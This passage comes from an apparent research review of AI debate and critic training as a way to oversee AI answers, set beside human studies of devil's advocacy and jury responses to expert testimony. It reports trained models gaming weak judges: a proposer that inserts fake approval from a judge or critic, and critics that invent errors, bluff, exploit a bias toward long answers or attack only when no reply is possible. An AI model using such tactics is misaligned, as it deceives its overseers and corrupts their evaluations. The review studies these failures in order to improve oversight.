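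The consultants' confidence wouldn't have helped the judge spot wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and measured the squared difference from 1 when the consultant's answer was right and from 0 when it was wrong. They describe the consultants as well calibrated when right, with scores around 0.1, and much worse when wrong, with scores around 0.5. But a model that always reported high confidence would get 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so the consultants seem to have been confident most of the time, whether or not they were right.

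This also weakens the theoretical argument for the procedure. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two consultants will agree on the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse consultant's average calibration score. That guarantee beats a coin flip only if β is below 0.0625, but the lowest possible score on their scale is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The theorem may hold for better-calibrated models, but it can't explain these results.

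The biggest limitation for training critics is that Jiang and colleagues assume honest consultants that generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They accept that a dishonest consultant would threaten disagreement resolution as much as debate. They tried telling one consultant to be more or less agreeable, and selecting its most persuasive message from up to four. The judge got 84 to 90 of 126 questions right in every variation. But none of the consultants had anything to gain from a wrong verdict. A critic rewarded for winning would have a reason to keep objecting after the proposer had answered its point, because it would lose by conceding.

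### What a direct test would need

A direct test could give the same critic the same set of right and wrong answers and change only its instructions. The critic would be told to attack a hidden premise in one condition, a stated step in another, and any target it chose in a third. The proposer could reply. Researchers would compare hit rates and false-alarm rates, and record whether the judge had checked the premise.

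The test should also ask judges for their opinion before they see the attack. Carro and colleagues did this and found that judges who started with less confidence gained more from debate. The test could reasonably take its correct answers from the expert-labelled solutions that Recchia and colleagues collected in *FindTheFlaws*. Annotators would first have to sort the errors into false statements, false hidden premises and bad inferences, and they may find this hard to do consistently.

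### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Management researchers have studied a similar question for decades, using people rather than AI and usually business plans. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan and its assumptions. In dialectical inquiry, the group identifies the plan's assumptions, builds a rival plan on opposing ones, and debates the two. Devil's advocacy is much like AI critique, while dialectical inquiry is closer to a debate between rival answers. Both methods expose assumptions, but dialectical inquiry does so more systematically. If exposing assumptions mattered most, dialectical inquiry should have an advantage.

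Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found no such advantage in a longitudinal laboratory study of fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than consensus-seeking discussion, but neither did better than the other.

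One explanation is that groups with built-in conflict make better use of what their members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its average member. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups didn't. The improvement in assumptions is encouraging for critics that challenge them. However, business strategies have no known correct answer to check against. These studies measured the quality of recommendations and assumptions, and a plan can be well argued and still fail.

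In some earlier studies, people learned to predict something from several imperfect cues, a task with a more objective outcome. Schweiger and Finger (1984) described the findings of these studies as equivocal. Their own results suggested that the order in which people received the material might matter, and they questioned whether earlier experiments had set up the two methods properly. The evidence from prediction tasks therefore looks weaker than the evidence from rated plans.

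Assigning someone to disagree may also be less useful than finding someone who really does. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent confirmation bias in how people searched for information, though this doesn't show that they reached more accurate conclusions.

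Reviews of devil's advocacy reach different conclusions about how well it works. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on methods that intelligence analysts use and rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, cite academic studies in which the method didn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. That could happen if people defeat a weak objection and conclude that their view has passed a serious test. An AI judge might make the same mistake when a proposer answers an irrelevant attack on a hidden premise.

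### Assumption checks in intelligence analysis

The key assumptions check, a technique used by intelligence agencies, comes even closer to targeting hidden premises. Analysts write down the assumptions that guide how they interpret the evidence, and question each one. American agencies expanded their use of this and other structured techniques after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

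Artner and colleagues, working for the research organisation RAND, looked at 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Only six made explicit use of structured techniques, and one of those rested largely on an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they:

- set out the evidence for and against it,
- noted what information was missing,
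- considered what would follow if it was wrong,
- and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was.

An appendix recorded how confident the analysts were in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it. An AI critic could use the same list, and knowing how much the conclusion depends on each premise would help it avoid attacking premises that don't matter.

The RAND reviewers thought the assumption check helped this assessment's analysts consider a range of plausible outcomes, and that papers with such checks distinguished especially clearly between assumptions and judgments. In another document, they found a crucial assumption that was open to challenge and thought an explicit check would have helped. But the reviewers knew which technique the analysts had used, and they gave opinions about quality without measuring whether the assessments turned out to be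 correct. No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether assumption checks make analysts more accurate.

Researchers have done more to test a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations, rate how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. They also consider how their conclusion would change if they had misread a few critical pieces of evidence. The technique mainly tests conclusions, so studies of it provide only indirect evidence about targeting hidden premises. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, noted that there was little evidence on whether structured techniques work.

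Fifty British analysts took part in a controlled test of this technique. Half had just been trained in it and had to use it, while the other half could work however they liked. They read about a detained man from a fictional region and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. The materials gave the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, along with how common each characteristic was in each tribe. A standard calculation from these figures gives the correct probability for each tribe.

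| | Used the technique | Worked freely |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The technique didn't improve accuracy. The analysts who worked freely made smaller errors on average, with a medium effect size (Cohen's d of 0.43), but the difference could be due to chance. Simple arithmetic helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted figures cut it to 9.

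The last row shows that analysts who used the technique were far better at recognising which facts were informative, but they didn't turn that knowledge into better probabilities. Analysts who worked freely tended to make smaller errors if they rated the facts well, but this relationship was almost absent among those who used the technique. Attacking hidden premises could likewise make judges much better at recognising what an argument depends on without making their verdicts more accurate. An experiment that measured only whether judges noticed the premise could therefore make the attack look more useful than it is.

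### Reconciling the human and AI results

The results of the management studies and the AI experiment seem to conflict on whether consensus helps. Managers made better decisions when someone had to object than when they aimed for agreement, but AI judges did better when consultants could agree than when they had to keep arguing.

The difference in what they measured could explain this, but so could the procedures. Jiang and colleagues' consultants began with different answers and had to list their disagreements before they could settle on one. This procedure combined the built-in conflict of devil's advocacy with the freedom to concede. A consensus group of managers might agree without anyone raising a serious objection, and a debater with an assigned side has to keep objecting even after a good reply. Both sets of results are compatible with the idea that people and models benefit from examining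 a real disagreement, as long as they can change their answers.

That is a reason to let critics challenge hidden premises, but not to reward them for doing so regardless of the result. A critic that must always attack a hidden premise resembles an assigned devil's advocate, and will have to attack true premises whenever it can't find a false one. It would be better to let the critic stay silent if it has no reason to doubt a premise, and withdraw its objection once the proposer has supported the premise.

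## Attacking the inference or the source

An undercutting attack challenges the support for a conclusion without arguing that the conclusion is false. For example, a critic might show that a coding model generated its tests from its own patch, which makes passing those tests weaker evidence that the patch is correct. A judge who can answer only "right" or "wrong" cannot report that a conclusion is unsupported but may still be true.

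### Right, wrong or undecided

In this example, learning where the tests came from lowered the judge's confidence that the patch worked from 92% back to the original 70%. The verdict should be the same at both levels, so researchers who look only at accuracy can't tell whether the judge understood the objection or ignored it.

Now suppose the judge had started at 40%. The passing tests would raise this to

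(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 76%,

and the objection would bring it back to 40%. This time the verdict should change from "right" to "wrong," although the objection is no better than before.

Criminal courts deal with this by giving the prosecution the burden of proof. Jurors can return "not guilty" because they think the defendant is innocent or because the evidence failed to prove guilt. A debate could give the proposer the same burden and have the judge reject any answer that lacks a sound argument. But if 70% of such answers are right, 70% of the rejections will be mistakes.

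Another option is to let the judge say "undecided." Suppose a judge gets 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.8 for "undecided." It should then choose "right" or "wrong" only when it is more than 80% sure.

| What the judge has heard | Probability that the patch works | Two-way verdict | Verdict with "undecided" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tests pass | 92% | Right | Right |
| The model generated the tests from the patch | 70% | Right | Undecided |
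| The patched program still crashes | Close to 0% | Wrong | Wrong |

Someone still has to decide how to reward the proposer and the critic when the judge is undecided. In CHAL, the debate system with a menu of attacks, the adjudicator could leave individual challenges unresolved, but not the final answer.

A probability is more informative than either kind of verdict. If researchers score the judge by squared error, a judge that stays at 92% when the objection should lower the figure to 70% has an expected penalty of 0.258, compared with 0.210 for a judge that moves to 70%. The judge then has a reason to consider the objection even when it wouldn't change the verdict. Repeated votes are a poor substitute for a probability. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on each exchange, but a judge that always picks the likelier answer would vote 8–0 at both 92% and 70%, so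 the critic would get no credit for a sound objection.

### Can people and models withdraw a conclusion?

In simple cases, people readily give up an inference when they learn of another condition it may depend on. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne gave people sentences such as "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write." Nearly everyone concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library," most people no longer drew that conclusion. Psychologists call this the suppression effect.

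Adding "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library" didn't have this effect, because a textbook is just another reason to study. The two extra sentences have the same form, so people had to use what they knew about libraries to tell a disabling condition from an alternative reason.

Nobody in the experiment said that the library was closed, though. People gave up the conclusion after someone merely mentioned something that could prevent it. A critic could exploit this by adding an "unless" clause that it has no evidence for. Denise Cummins and colleagues found in 1991 that people were also less willing to draw causal conclusions when they could easily think, on their own, of conditions that would prevent the effect.

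*Belief Revision* (2024) turned Byrne's task into a test for language models. A model draws a conclusion from two premises, receives a third, and decides whether to keep its conclusion. The third premise is either a disabling condition or an alternative reason, so a model can't do well by always giving up its conclusion or by never doing so. Models generally struggled, and those good at giving up conclusions often did worse when they should have kept them. The answer key follows the majority of people in the original experiments, so the test measures agreement with human reasoning, which isn't always correct.

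Models may also have trouble treating a question as undecided. In a problem from *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), rules conflicted over a statement and none had priority, so neither the statement nor its negation could be proved. ChatGPT didn't seem to allow for that possibility. This was an early experiment with an old model. But a judge with the same fault would treat the loss of support for an answer as support for its opposite.

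### Explanations, sources and character

A critic can undercut the patch argument in at least three ways, each of which leaves the judge with something different to find out.

| Form of attack | Example | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Another explanation of the evidence | The tests pass because the model generated them from the patch | Would the tests pass even if the patch were broken? |
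| An unreliable source | The test runner sometimes records a timeout as a pass | How often is the runner wrong about tests like these? |
| The speaker's character | The coding model has lied about test results before | Does the argument depend on the model's word? |

A counterargument that offers another explanation for the evidence is often the easiest to assess, because it describes how the evidence could have arisen if the conclusion were false. A source's unreliability is usually a reason to give its evidence less weight. For example, a report from a test runner that mislabels one test in a thousand is still good evidence.

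Attacks on character are the most open to abuse. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes the basic scheme: X is a bad person, so we should not accept X's argument. The critical questions are whether the accusation is true and whether it is relevant to the claim. Such an attack is legitimate when the judge has to take the speaker's word for something and the accusation bears on whether that word is reliable, though logicians traditionally treated the pattern as a fallacy. If the coding model reports that all the tests passed and the judge can't see the log, a history of false reports is relevant unless the judge can run the tests.

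Such attacks are even less useful in AI debate. Many experiments use two copies of the same model, so a true accusation about the model's honesty applies equally to the accuser. The accusation is also equally true whether the model's answer is right or wrong, so it can't help the judge tell which. Evidence about the particular case, such as a log showing that the model reported a result before the tests had finished, is more useful.

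Gajewska and colleagues model political debate by multiplying an argument's logical status by the speaker's credibility, which is either 1 or 0. A successful attack on a speaker's character therefore defeats everything the speaker argues. This may describe how some voters respond to candidates, but a judge who followed the same rule would reject a valid proof if its author had been discredited.

### How models reply to character attacks

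Gajewska and colleagues also tested how models respond to attacks on their character. They took 97 exchanges from American presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character, and had five models reply either as a generic debater or as the candidate under attack.

The researchers sorted the replies into three types. A rebuttal contradicts the accusation. For example, someone accused of lacking the stamina for office could describe a demanding travel schedule. The second type undercuts the accusation's reasoning, and the third attacks the accuser's character.

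| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutting | Counterattack on character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Five models as generic debaters, average | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Five models in the candidate's role, average | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro as a generic debater | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 as a generic debater | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as a generic debater | 70% | 27% | 3% |

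Gajewska and colleagues see the lack of counterattacks as a weakness and attribute it to safety training, though they didn't compare models with and without that training. In a debate meant to find the truth, the lack of counterattacks looks more like a strength, because whether the accuser is corrupt rarely has any bearing on the other candidate's stamina.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. One human expert and two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, labelled the replies, and both models were also among those tested. They agreed reasonably well with the expert (kappas of 0.62 and 0.63). The researchers didn't measure whether any type of reply helped an audience reach a more accurate view.

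### Discerning or merely distrustful?

Psychologists have studied attacks on sources with mock jurors, who read or hear a simulated trial and give a verdict. Wise, Sartori and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, distinguish two effects of such attacks. An attack can make jurors sceptical, so that they trust every witness less, or sensitive, so that they learn to separate good testimony from bad. Scepticism raises both the attack's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, while sensitivity widens the gap between them.

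Increased scepticism seems to be much more common than increased sensitivity. Wise and colleagues report that expert testimony about the weaknesses of eyewitnesses made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995. Eight of those studies could also measure sensitivity, and only two found an increase.

Other experiments test attacks on scientific experts, through cross-examination by the opposing lawyer or testimony from an expert for the other side. The best designs use both sound and flawed research, because attacks on flawed research alone can show only how often people detect real flaws, not how often they wrongly reject sound research. *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) varied the quality of an experiment that an expert described in a workplace harassment case. The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews this and later studies in the Association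 for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The table summarises the results she reports.

| Problem with the evidence | Attack | Did it help jurors recognise the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The study didn't measure what it was meant to (1999) | Cross-examination | No |
| The study had no control group (2015) | Cross-examination | Yes |
| The psychological test was unreliable (2019) | Cross-examination | No |
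| Flawed research (2008 and 2009) | Opposing expert | No, jurors doubted both experts |
| Flawed research (2015) | Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Yes |

In the 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave conventional opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution had an expert, even when the defence's research was sound and even when the prosecution's expert didn't discuss it. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, by Levett, reports three further studies in which a conventional opposing expert again produced general scepticism.

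Cross-examination may not help jurors recognise bad testing even when the expert admits a possible flaw. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises the 2019 study, in which 192 mock jurors heard about an intelligence test. In one version, the expert admitted under cross-examination that her expectations could have biased the results. Jurors still didn't distinguish good testing from bad.

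The two successes suggest that jurors need to understand why a flaw matters. A missing control group is a fairly familiar problem, and the visual demonstration showed jurors how the flaws invalidated the expert's conclusions. An AI critic should probably explain how the tests could pass even if the patch were broken, instead of just saying that they aren't independent.

### Attacks on the evidence and attacks on the witness

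Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested whether criticising the evidence adds anything to criticising the person. They played recordings of a trial to 192 students, who then deliberated in juries of six. The plaintiff blamed his cancer on chemicals at work, and two experts disagreed about whether the chemicals cause cancer. One described a strong study in rats. The other's study had no control group, dosed the rats unrealistically and hadn't been peer reviewed.

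In every version, lawyers attacked both experts' credentials, fees and frequent court appearances. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak study. The table shows how credible jurors found each expert, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Attacks and time of rating | Strong expert | Weak expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks only, before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
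| Personal attacks only, after deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Study's flaws as well, before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Study's flaws as well, after deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Exposing the flaws improved jurors' verdicts, and after deliberation they trusted the strong expert more and the weak expert less. Jurors could tell the experts apart, but conditions were favourable because the lawyers criticised only the study that deserved it. The experiment therefore can't show whether jurors would have resisted an equally confident attack on the strong study.

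Personal information about the experts could still be persuasive. Juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when members who already favoured it devoted more of their comments to the experts' credentials and pay. These comments presumably helped because the people making them were right, and a debater with the wrong answer could use the same material.

Attacking a witness can help jurors when the attack is based on a relevant track record. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, had 1,420 people read about a forensic examiner who had matched a fingerprint or bite mark to a defendant. Some examiners had made no mistakes in the past year's proficiency tests, and others had made six. Cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record, and had less effect when the record was perfect. But participants still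 voted to convict 71% of the time when the examiner had a poor record. This suggests that jurors can respond sensibly to a number that bears directly on the source's reliability.

A specific objection also seems more persuasive than a general one. In Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, a defence expert responded to a fingerprint match in one of three ways:

- by explaining the general risk of error in fingerprint comparison,
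- by concluding that this particular print wasn't suitable for comparison,
- or by concluding that the print wasn't the defendant's.

The first two are undercutting attacks and the third is a rebutting attack. All three changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, but the two based on new evidence about the print worked best. Their effect depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. The experiment measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so the more persuasive attacks could also mislead people more when they are wrong.

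A poor reply won't undo a successful attack. In *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence* (2025), cross-examination made jurors less certain, and pointing out afterwards that courts routinely admit firearms evidence didn't make them more certain again. The jurors may have been right, since routine use doesn't show that a method is accurate.

### A language model on the jury

One firearms case allows a direct comparison between people and a language model. *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) presented the case to people, and *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) gave it to GPT-4o. In the case, a masked robber fired a shot in a shop, and an expert compared the bullet with the defendant's gun. Under cross-examination, the expert admitted to relying on personal judgment,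 claimed never to have made an error, and did not know about a major scientific report that criticised the field.

Cross-examination had no apparent effect on the human jurors' verdicts. With GPT-4o, it cut guilty verdicts from 521 to 4, out of 2,800 runs in each condition. Half of the runs also included material from the scientific report, and only one of those ended in a guilty verdict. In runs without the report where the expert used the wording recommended by the US Department of Justice, GPT-4o convicted 76% of the time without cross-examination and never with it.

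GPT-4o also gave a probability that the defendant had fired the gun. With the Department of Justice wording, its average across all conditions was 63%, close to people's 69%. Yet GPT-4o convicted in 19% of runs, while people convicted 62% of the time. Most of the difference in verdicts seems to come from GPT-4o requiring more certainty than people did before convicting.

When the expert called the comparison inconclusive, cross-examination slightly raised GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the defendant had fired the gun, but it lowered the estimate after every other finding. This makes sense if the model had treated the inconclusive result as evidence of innocence, because discrediting the expert should then move the estimate back up. If the model had simply distrusted the prosecution, it would have lowered the estimate here too.

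Still, Pompedda and colleagues didn't include an expert with a well-validated method, so they couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. GPT-4o may have recognised a good criticism, or it may be swayed by any confident cross-examination. The model dates from August 2024, and newer ones could behave differently.

A good criticism of a source also shouldn't always reduce its value to zero. According to the scientific report, the one appropriately designed study of firearm examiners was consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 1 in 46. Suppose examiners always recognise a true match, and a juror starts out 10% sure that the bullet came from the defendant's gun. After a reported match, the probability should be

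0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 46) ≈ 84%.

A juror could reasonably acquit at 84%, because conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But a debate judge asked which answer is more likely should still say the gun matches.

The human results are therefore a poor guide to how strongly models will respond. Students may miss a flaw because they don't understand research methods, which is less likely with a current model. GPT-4o had probably encountered criticism of firearms evidence in training but may not have applied it until someone raised the issue. A critic could help such a judge by prompting it to use what it learned in training.

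The distinction between scepticism and sensitivity does carry over, and researchers could test it by asking a model judge for a probability before the proposer's argument, after the argument, and again after the attack. They would make the same objection in cases where it is true and cases where it is false, with evidence the judge can check. If the coding model did generate the tests from the patch, a good judge should return to roughly its first probability. If the log shows that a person wrote the tests before the patch, the judge should stay at its second.

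## Which attacks critics learn when they are rewarded for winning

Most of the critics described so far objected because a prompt told them to. Reinforcement learning can teach a critic to ignore its prompt if doing something else earns more reward. In the usual design, the critic's reward is 1 − r whether or not the proposer's answer is right, where r is the proposer's share of the judge's votes.

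Let p be the share of the proposer's answers that are right. The critic's average reward is then

p × false-alarm rate + (1 − p) × hit rate.

If the proposer is right 75% of the time, a critic gains 2.5 points of reward by raising its hit rate 10 points and 7.5 by raising its false-alarm rate 10 points. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the gains are 0.5 and 9.5. So the more often the proposer is right, the more a critic gains from learning to defeat right answers.

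Rewarding a critic for winning will reinforce bad objections if they persuade the judge. If the judge can tell they are bad, the critic can earn more reward only by finding real flaws.

The incentives are more balanced when experimenters give two debaters rival answers, because each debater has to defend the wrong answer about half the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters this way on questions about long texts. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not make judges more accurate.

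### Training a proposer and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative experiment with the 1 − r reward. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the fixed judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself, and the model playing proposer and critic started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

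The judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was right. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained the proposer on them directly.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge by writing comments made to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

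In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the others. The proposer's solution included made-up approval from a critic and a judge, and the real judge accepted it. A critic could have refuted the solution by attacking the assumption about letter 9.

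Adding a critic raised the proposer's peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues are very confident that the critic helped, but acknowledge that their statistics overstate this confidence by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth both fell as training continued, whereas with a critic both held up for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it is very useful if accuracy doesn't collapse afterwards.

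### What the critic learned to say

Kenton and colleagues describe the objections that became common during training but don't classify them by type of attack, so the third column below adds the nearest type for each.

| Judge | Objection | Nearest attack | How the judge responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The solution skips a step or makes an unjustified claim | Undermining if the claim is false, otherwise a sufficiency objection | Often convinced |
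| Standard | The problem's wording is ambiguous, for example about whether numbers are real or complex | Undermining, aimed at a hidden premise about the question | Some votes, but rarely a majority |
| Weakened | The solution contains a line that the critic made up, or misreads the problem when it doesn't | Undermining, with a false claim | Easily swayed |
| Weakened | The proposer copied something incorrectly | Undermining | Not reported separately |

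Rebutting attacks aren't among the critic's main strategies. This makes sense if judges are harder to convince of a rival answer than of a flaw in the answer they are reading.

The first row includes the best objections and some of the worst. In one debate, the problem was to find the smallest value of an expression that depends on a quantity E. The proposer showed that E must be at least 3.62 and got 15.86 by evaluating the expression at that value. This answer relied on the hidden premise that E can equal 3.62. The critic pointed out that it can't, because a certain equation must have three positive solutions and has only one real solution when E is 3.62. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, but neither the critic nor the judge had to find it.

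In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that turn three expressions into a geometric sequence. The critic called the reasoning contradictory and said that the proposer had failed to prove that these were the only solutions. Unlike the similar-sounding objection in the earlier debate, this one did not identify anything false, because the proposer had reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, and had checked the one special case separately. The judge went through the algebra and accepted the answer.

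The critic's instructions made little difference to what it learned. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest possible evidence against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did with either prompt.

Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the models to mislead the judge. When they told the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, because right answers won more often. With a weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. It invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't stop it, since the same scoring method gave it no comparable reason to change.

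### Word limits and replies

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think training will normally lead critics to exploit judges in this kind of way unless something restrains them. They set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward from critics that exceeded them.

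The word limits kept the game balanced, although critics limited to 150 words became more aggressive and used more bold type. The limits also made subtle errors harder to explain. Brevity doesn't favour true objections over false ones, because "This step is unjustified" takes only four words, while a counterexample may need several lines of working.

Letting the proposer reply to the critic worked better against invented errors. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. This judge did worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply. A proposer trained with this judge and a reply turn became almost as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply.

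The critic bluffed much as before despite the added turn, and the proposer replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. If a critic misquotes a solution, the proposer can quote the actual line.

In preliminary runs, replies did not help the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that replies made little difference to more capable judges.

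### Why sufficiency objections win

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that used easier mathematics problems and kept the models' reasoning short. Its proposer also became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge by insisting, in harsh language, that solutions were incomplete and not good enough as proofs. A small judge soon began rejecting many more correct answers, and a stronger judge did so more gradually.

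In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published results come from a single run of each version, so the details could differ in another run.

A sufficiency objection takes little effort, because the critic doesn't have to solve the problem or even read the solution closely. The same objection also works on every problem, so each win makes the critic more likely to use it again, whereas the critic usually has to find a new flaw in each solution to make a real criticism.

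Another result from Kenton and colleagues supports this explanation. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, what the proposer learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next. This result is about proposers, but it should apply to critics too.

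Such objections are also hard to refute. The proposer can answer a claim about line 12 by quoting line 12, but "this isn't rigorous enough" doesn't refer to any particular line. If the proposer adds more detail, the critic can call that incomplete too. Unless somebody has told the judge how much detail is enough, it isn't clear when the proposer has answered the objection.

The objection may even be true. Few solutions prove every step, and 40 passing tests never quite prove that a patch works. But suppose that 90% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones leave something unproved. If a judge starts out 75% sure of an answer, learning that its solution has such a gap should lower that only to

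(0.75 × 0.90) ÷ (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.675 ÷ 0.9125 ≈ 74%.

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones before the critic is trained, and 20% and 5% afterwards. If three quarters of the answers are right, the judge's verdicts are then correct only 39% of the time. But the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, now by a factor of four, so training continues to favour right answers. The signal is weaker, since the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 15, and it would disappear if the critic could get every answer rejected.

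This may be acceptable if the developer only wants the proposer's answers, but it would be a serious problem for anyone planning to use the trained critic to check other answers.

### Choosing the most persuasive critique

A critic may be useful without being trained to win. Arcadia Alignment tested this with 28 problems in programming, formal proof and grid puzzles. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers told the critic not to concede, even when the solution was right. They then applied best-of-N sampling to both the solutions and the critiques, using a weaker judge's scores.

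On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest without a critique lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented that drop, but replacing it with the most persuasive of ten critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. The experiment was too small to detect modest effects, and Arcadia Alignment treats the effect of selecting for persuasiveness as an open question.

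Choosing more persuasive critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, and those critiques tended to include a calculated counterexample. It hurt on another problem, where even the strongest critic couldn't find a working counterexample and instead raised general worries about the program's search method.

One of the counterexamples shows what this selection rewards. The program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. In the simplest interesting case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row, and the formula gives 6 moves.

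One critic tried this case, miscalculated, and got the same answer as the formula. It had already tried two other cases that also matched, and it ended by saying the formula would almost certainly fail somewhere else. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the correct average was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The case was a counterexample, but its true average is 5. The walker takes one move to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge had to answer in one word, so it had no room to work out the average and catch the winning critic's error.

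Arcadia Alignment noticed a related problem with critics that list false flaws before finding a real one. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so it looked for flaws while writing its critique. By the time it found a real flaw, it had raised and withdrawn several false ones, and the judge no longer trusted the critic. Letting critics think before they write should help.

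According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Choosing the most persuasive critique added little, except on programming problems with a reply turn. A developer might therefore do better to collect several independent critiques than to search for the most damaging one.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, and they infer that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right, because a proposer has far more chances to find what a fixed critic misses during a long training run than when choosing among 20 solutions.

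### Letting the critic agree, and penalising bad objections

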